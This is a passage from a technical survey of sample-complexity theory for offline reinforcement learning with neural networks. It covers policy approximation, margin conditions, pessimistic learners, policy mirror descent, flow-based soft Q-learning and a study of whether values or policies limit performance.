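Bray's argument does not apply directly to Jentzen and colleagues' theorem. The multilevel scheme draws next states from the dynamics instead of from the whole cube, so it doesn't need a density or a bound $K_p$. In the row of averaging variables, each variable can stay close to its previous value, which is impossible for nearly all variables in Rust's class.

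However, the new theorem is limited by its fixed discount factor γ. Information in the row of variables moves one place per step, so an event at one end of 24 variables takes 23 steps to reach the other. At γ = ½, a reward 23 steps ahead counts for about one ten-millionth as much as an immediate one. If distant variables matter, γ must approach 1 as the number of variables d grows, and the exponent in the theorem's bound then grows without limit.

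## Policies as networks

Most of the results so far concern networks that approximate a Q-function, but the learner needs a policy, which contains less information than a Q-function. Adding any function of the state alone to $Q^*$, however complicated, leaves the best action in every state unchanged. On CartPole, a good policy may need only the sign of one weighted sum of the four state variables, even though the value function can be nonlinear in all four.

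A policy can also be harder to approximate than a Q-function, because it can jump where the best action changes. With continuous actions, the learner usually needs a policy network anyway. Without one, the Walker's controller would have to search over six joint commands for the highest Q-value at every time step.

### Where the best action changes

With finitely many actions, a greedy policy changes only at boundaries where two actions tie. A ReLU network is continuous, so where an action's probability jumps from 0 to 1, the network must be off by at least ½ somewhere near the jump. It can only approximate the jump with a ramp, and making the ramp steep keeps the region of large error small.

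Petersen and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, worked out how many weights this takes. Suppose the boundary has smoothness α, meaning that near each of its points one coordinate is an α-smooth function of the other d − 1. By the usual grid count, a network needs about $h^{-(d-1)/\alpha}$ weights to place the boundary to within a distance h. It then errs on a fraction of the cube of order h, so its root-mean-square error is about √h, and an error of ε takes about $\varepsilon^{-2(d-1)/\alpha}$ weights. For 24 inputs and α = 2, choosing the wrong action in at most 10% of states takes about 10^11.5 weights, only about a factor of three below the 10¹² for a general Q-function.

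*Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively* (Imaizumi and Fukumizu, 2019) gives the matching result for samples. If the boundary has smoothness α and the function is constant on either side, the squared error of a least-squares network trained on $n$ samples falls like $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+d-1)}$, up to logarithms. In the same example, being wrong in 10% of states then takes about $10^{12.5}$ samples. The learner sees noisy values of the function itself, which fits imitating a logged policy but not learning the best action, because a log does not record which action would have been best.

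The greedy policy can have an irregular decision boundary even when the Q-function is smooth. Suppose the difference in value between two actions never exceeds 0.001 but changes sign a thousand times across the state space. The greedy policy then switches actions a thousand times, although always choosing the same action would lose at most 0.001 per decision. The boundary is guaranteed to be as smooth as the Q-function only if the difference in value changes across it at a rate bounded away from zero. How closely a network copies the optimal policy is therefore a poor measure of how much reward it loses.

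### When a rough Q-estimate is enough

The action gap of a state is the difference in value between its best and second-best actions. Suppose an estimate lies within b of $Q^*$ everywhere. The greedy policy for that estimate can choose the wrong action only where the gap is at most 2b, and it then loses at most 2b in value. If few states have such small gaps, the average loss is much smaller than b.

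A margin condition limits how often the best and second-best actions have nearly equal values. It requires the share of states where the gap between these values is below u to be at most of order $u^\omega$, for some exponent ω. If the estimated action values are off by at most b, the greedy policy's average loss per decision is then at most of order $b\cdot b^\omega=b^{1+\omega}$. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Kallus and Uehara, 2021) proves bounds of this kind. For linear function classes, the policy's loss can fall like 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

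Regression usually controls only the root-mean-square error $b$. To bound the loss, we can then split the states at some gap $u$. States with smaller gaps contribute at most about $b\,u^{\omega/2}$. In the other states, a mistake requires an error of order $u$, so they contribute at most about $b^2/u$. The best choice of $u$ gives a bound of order $b^{(2+2\omega)/(2+\omega)}$. The table shows the samples needed for an average loss of 0.1 per decision with 24 inputs and α = 2, ignoring constants and the horizon.

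| Margin exponent ω | Estimate accurate everywhere | Estimate accurate on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no condition) | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| ½ | 10^9.3 | 10^11.7 |
| 1 | 10⁷ | 10^10.5 |

An exponent of 1 is typical when the gap grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, and ½ when it grows in proportion to the square of that distance. A larger exponent is possible only if the policy rarely comes near a tie, because the gap between two Lipschitz functions can grow at most linearly.

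The gain is larger over a long horizon. With H = 100, perfect coverage and no margin condition, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires an error of about 10⁻⁵ in each round of fitted Q-iteration. With ω = 1 and an estimate that is accurate everywhere, an error of 3 × 10⁻⁴ is enough, and the sample size falls from about 10⁷⁰ to 10⁴⁹. The dimension still multiplies the exponent, and the margin condition must hold for the states that the learned policy visits. For continuous actions there is no gap between the best action and the rest, since the best action always has neighbours that are almost as good.

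Kolomeytsev derives a similar gain for deep V-learning, which selects actions with a predictive model and a learned state value. Let Λ combine the error of the scores used to compare actions with the network's drift since its last frozen copy. Under the margin condition, the error from choosing wrong actions has an $L^p$ norm of order $\Lambda^{1+\omega/p}$, and a one-step example shows that this exponent cannot be improved. The value of p depends on coverage, since p = 1 requires a bounded density ratio and p = 2 requires only that the ratio have a bounded mean square. The regression error still enters the policy's loss in direct proportion. Deep V-learning collects new data while it trains, so the result does not directly apply to a fixed dataset.

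### A pessimistic learner with two networks

Wu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a method that uses ReLU networks for both the Q-function and the policy. The learner gives every candidate policy π a score:

1. Keep all Q-networks f whose estimated squared Bellman error for π on the log is at most a tolerance δ.
2. Among these, find the one that makes π look worst relative to the logged actions.
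3. Choose the policy whose worst case is best.

In a formula,

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{f:\ \mathcal E(\pi,f)\le\delta}\ \mathbb E_{\text{log}}\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big],$$

where f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions of π. The true function $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error, so if the class contains it, the score cannot exceed the true average advantage of π over the logged actions. H times the score is then a lower bound on how much π improves on the logging policy. If an action never appears in the log, many functions that give it a very low value pass the test, so a policy that relies on it scores badly.

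The Bellman error has the double-sampling bias described earlier. Wu and colleagues remove it by subtracting the smallest error that any function in the class achieves on the same targets. This works only under Bellman completeness, which the theorem assumes for every candidate policy.

With n logged transitions, the learned policy's score falls short of the best possible score by at most

$$C_1\,d^{\,c}\,n^{-\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}(\log n)^{2+1/\eta}+C_2\sqrt{\delta}$$

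on average, where c depends on α, and η describes how quickly the data forget the past. Here d counts states and actions, and both the Q-functions and the policies' probability densities have smoothness α > 1. The networks have a width of order $n^{d/(2d+4\alpha)}$ and a depth of order log n.

The exponent is the same as in ordinary regression, so also learning a policy network does not worsen the dependence on n. The required sample size is again $\varepsilon^{-2-d/\alpha}$, or 10¹⁷ for the Walker at α = 2 and ε = 0.1. The tolerance δ can shrink as n grows, but it must stay large enough for some network to pass the test.

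Wu and colleagues stress that their constant is polynomial in d. At α = 2 it is d², or 900 for the Walker's 30 inputs. But the constant multiplies the error, and offsetting it takes $900^{17}$, or about 10⁵⁰, times as many samples. Their approximation result also uses networks whose width contains a factor of $3^d$, about 2 × 10¹⁴ for the Walker. The estimation error grows in proportion to the width, so the error bound should include this factor too, but the stated bound omits it.

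### Dependent data and partial coverage

Most of the theorems in earlier sections assume independent transitions, but a real log consists of trajectories, whose transitions are dependent. Wu and colleagues allow this dependence and assume that the correlation between the past and the state k steps later shrinks like $e^{-bk^\eta}$. In their concentration inequality, n dependent transitions count as about $n/(\log n)^{2/\eta}$ independent ones. For η = 1, a log of 100,000 transitions is equivalent to about 750 independent transitions. The process must also be stationary, which excludes a log recorded while the logging policy was still improving.

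The theorem requires coverage only of the learned policy and of policies near the best pessimistic one, and its constants depend on their density ratios. However, one step of the proof divides by 1 − γκ, where κ is the density ratio of the best pessimistic policy, so κ must be below 1/γ, which is 1.0101 at γ = 0.99. At that γ, the policy's share of visits to any region can exceed the share in the logged data by at most about one percentage point. With rewards between 0 and 1, its value can exceed that of the logging policy by at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A different proof might avoid the division, but the current theorem covers little more than imitation of the logging policy when the horizon is long.

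The smoothness assumption on policies is also restrictive. A deterministic policy over continuous actions has no density. If a policy confines each of the Walker's six commands to a tenth of its range, its density must reach at least 10⁶. The constants in the theorem grow with the bound on the density.

### Two ways around the dimension

Wu and colleagues give two conditions under which another quantity replaces d in the rate. When states and actions lie on a set of Minkowski dimension d*, the rate becomes $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d_K)}$, where $d_K$ is of order $d^*/\lambda^2$. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much a linear compression of the inputs may distort distances. A larger λ lowers $d_K$ but increases the error through the factor $(1-\lambda)^{-\alpha/2}$.

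This theorem, unlike that of Ji and colleagues, does not require a positive reach, so it covers sets with corners, such as the pictures of a moving dot. But its exponent depends on a multiple of d* rather than d* itself. Two images of the Walker together with its six commands have d* of at most 24. At α = 2 and ε = 0.1, the best λ is near 0.9 and gives about 10³⁴ samples, ignoring other constants. An exponent with d* itself would give 10¹⁴, and one with the full d would give more than 10¹²⁰⁰⁰.

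The second condition is that the Q-functions and the policy densities are compositions of simple stages. Each component of a stage applies an optional linear map, then a function of at most $d_\ast$ numbers. The rate is $n^{-\alpha^*/(2\alpha^*+d_\ast)}$, where $\alpha^*$ is the smallest smoothness of any stage after correcting for later stages. The linear maps make the class larger than that of Fan and colleagues. For example, a function of one weighted sum of all the inputs has $d_\ast=1$.

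The theorem combines the largest $d_\ast$ with the smallest smoothness, even if they come from different stages. Suppose one stage has six inputs and smoothness 3, and a later stage has one input and smoothness 1. Fan and colleagues' rule uses the worst ratio of inputs to smoothness in any single stage, 6/3, and gives 10⁴ samples, while this theorem uses 6/1 and gives 10⁸. Completeness must also hold within the structured class, which is as rare here as in Fan and colleagues' theorem.

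### Policy mirror descent on a manifold

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization*, avoid approximating a jump directly. Their policy chooses among finitely many actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(f(s,a)/\tau)$, where f is a convolutional ReLU network and τ is a temperature. As τ falls, the policy approaches the greedy policy for f, while f itself stays continuous. Each iteration has two regressions:

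1. Fit a network to the current policy's Q-function.
2. Fit a new policy network to a weighted combination of the old policy network and the new Q-network, and lower the temperature.

The states lie on a d*-dimensional manifold with positive reach. The costs and the transition probabilities must be Lipschitz in the state with exponent α ≤ 1, with changes in the transition probabilities measured in total variation distance. Every policy's Q-function is then Lipschitz in the state with the same exponent, even if the policy is discontinuous.

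The second regression's targets are built from networks rather than the smooth functions they approximate, so roughness could build up over the iterations. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues restrict the networks to approximately Lipschitz functions, which satisfy $|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,\mathrm{dist}(x,y)^{\alpha}+2e$ for a small $e$. The old policy network has a weight below 1 in each new target, so the roughness adds up as a geometric series and stays bounded.

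To reach an expected loss of ε, the method needs about $\varepsilon^{-2-d^*/\alpha}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. This number depends only polynomially on the input dimension d. Because α cannot exceed 1, the exponent of 1/ε is at least 19 for the Walker's 17 state dimensions, compared with 10.5 for value-based methods with α = 2. It is unclear whether ReLU networks can keep more than approximate Lipschitz smoothness from one iteration to the next.

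The other factors in the bound are large. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, they include $H^{8+3d^*/\alpha}$, which is 10⁴⁰ for d* = 4, α = 1 and H = 100, and $|A|^{2+d^*/(2\alpha)}$, where |A| is the number of actions. With three settings per joint command, the second factor is about 10³⁰ for the Walker. Xu and colleagues suggest that simulated physics usually satisfies their Lipschitz condition, but deterministic simulators violate it. Without randomness, transitions to two different next states have a total variation distance of 1, however close together the states are.

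### Why this is not learning from a fixed log

Xu and colleagues' algorithm draws a state by running the current policy in the environment and stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ, so each draw takes 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. It then takes an action in that state and runs the policy again to obtain a target for the Q-function. Each iteration needs a new batch because an earlier policy generated the previous one.

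A fixed log provides neither the states that the new policy visits nor the continuations that follow its actions. Only the second regression could run on logged states without modification, since the learner can evaluate both networks at any state. An offline version would have to replace the first regression with a method such as fitted Q-evaluation, and would incur that method's horizon and coverage factors in every iteration.

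Xu and colleagues tested the method on CartPole with image inputs, using 8,192 samples per iteration and a maximum reward of 200. The table gives the midpoint and half-width of the range over five runs.

| Numbers per image | Best reward during training | Reward after the last iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 199.9 ± 0.1 | 188.1 ± 10.1 |
| 18,000 | 199.1 ± 0.9 | 193.7 ± 5.0 |
| 40,500 | 196.7 ± 1.5 | 186.6 ± 10.9 |

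Increasing the number of pixels ninefold made little difference, which rules out exponential growth with d over this range. The test cannot measure growth with d* because d* stayed the same, and rewards this close to the maximum can hide differences between resolutions.

### Policies that follow from a soft Q-function

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for random behaviour, equal to τ times the entropy of the policy in each state. The optimal policy is then $\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\tau)$, where $Q^*$ includes future bonuses. A good Q-network therefore determines the policy, so no second network is needed. This policy is as smooth in the state as $Q^*$, but its slopes can grow like 1/τ as τ shrinks and the policy approaches the greedy one.

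*Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) estimates this $Q^*$ from a fixed log. It follows Chen and colleagues' plan but uses flow models to generate the rewards and next states. A flow model turns random noise into samples by moving it along a learned velocity field.

Flow models more often represent the policy itself. A network that outputs a single Gaussian may average two good actions, such as steering left or right around an obstacle, into a bad one between them, while a flow can represent both. Cheng and colleagues describe Flow Q-Learning, which first fits a flow to the logged actions. It then trains a second network to produce, in one step, an action that has a high Q-value and is close to the flow's output.

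The squared Bellman residual of Cheng and colleagues' estimate is of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}\log^3 n$, where $d$ is the combined dimension of state and action. This is the minimax regression rate, so the curse of dimensionality remains. With ten state variables, two action variables and $\alpha = 2$, reaching a root-mean-square residual of 0.1 takes $10^8$ transitions.

That number covers only the final fit, because the theorem assumes that the flow models are already accurate. In this example, their squared error in the gradient of the log density must be at most 10⁻²⁰. If that error fell at the classical rate for a function of 22 variables, the next-state model alone would need about 10¹³⁰ transitions, compared with 10¹³ in Chen and colleagues' analysis. Much of the difference probably comes from the proof, which multiplies the model's error by a large factor near the end of the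 flow.

The bound also contains $\exp(4Q_{\max}/\tau)$, because the method estimates an integral over actions from random samples. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 0.2, this factor exceeds 10⁸⁶⁸. The guarantee is therefore vacuous for a nearly greedy policy unless the learner samples an enormous number of actions. The residual must also be small on the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. If the density ratio has a finite mean square, the squared residual there falls only like $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, which raises a required sample size of 10⁸ to 10¹⁶.

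Cheng and colleagues compared the method with SAC, CQL and MOPO. SAC is a maximum-entropy method with separate policy and value networks, and CQL lowers the values of actions outside the log. On a simulated task with four state variables, one action variable and two-peaked rewards, the new method earned 861.69, and the others earned between 504 and 534. On four logs of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it averaged 52.32 on a scale where 100 is an expert's score, compared with 48.05 for CQL, 47.32 for MOPO and 39.98 for SAC.

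The new method scored 64.03 on data from a medium-quality policy, against 49.42 for CQL, but 71.94 on the largest replay log, against 78.53 for SAC. The reported spreads measure variation across 100 test episodes, not between training runs. For HalfCheetah, the method drew its candidate actions from a state-dependent Gaussian instead of the fixed distribution in the theorem.

### Whether values or policies limit offline learning

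Benchmark scores like these do not separate errors in the Q-function from errors in the policy. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) separates them by training a value function on one amount of data, then a policy on another, and varying the two amounts independently. If only more policy data improves the results, the value function was not limiting performance. The experiments combine three ways of learning values with three ways of deriving a policy from them, on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks.

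How the policy was derived often mattered more than how the values were learned. One common approach, advantage-weighted regression, imitates the logged actions and gives exponentially larger weights to those with high estimated value. Another moves the policy's action in the direction that raises the Q-value, with a penalty for deviating from the logged action. The second usually performed better and improved more with additional data.

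One possible reason is that the weights reduce the effective sample size of the policy regression. If the exponents of the weights have a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, the effective sample size is only $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, of the number of transitions. A dataset of 100,000 transitions is then equivalent to about 1,800, and in high dimension the regression already had too little data. The Q-gradient uses every transition equally and can also move the policy to actions slightly beyond those in the dataset.

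The 2024 study also found that policies often failed on states they met only when acting. It compared their actions with an expert's on the training data, on held-out logged data and on the states the policies themselves reached. When the learner then received new data from its own behaviour, its error on the states it reached fell as its reward improved, while its error on logged states often hardly changed. Logs with wide coverage but mediocre actions could therefore be more useful than narrow logs of good behaviour.

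Two remedies adjusted the policy during deployment. One shifted each chosen action along the gradient of the Q-function, and the other continued to train the policy on the states it encountered. Both improved performance without changing the Q-function, so the Q-network contained information about the new states that the policy network had not learned.

Despite these results, values can still be hard to learn. In the 2025 experiments on long horizons, shortening the chain of Bellman updates and splitting the policy in two both helped, so either value learning or policy learning can limit performance.
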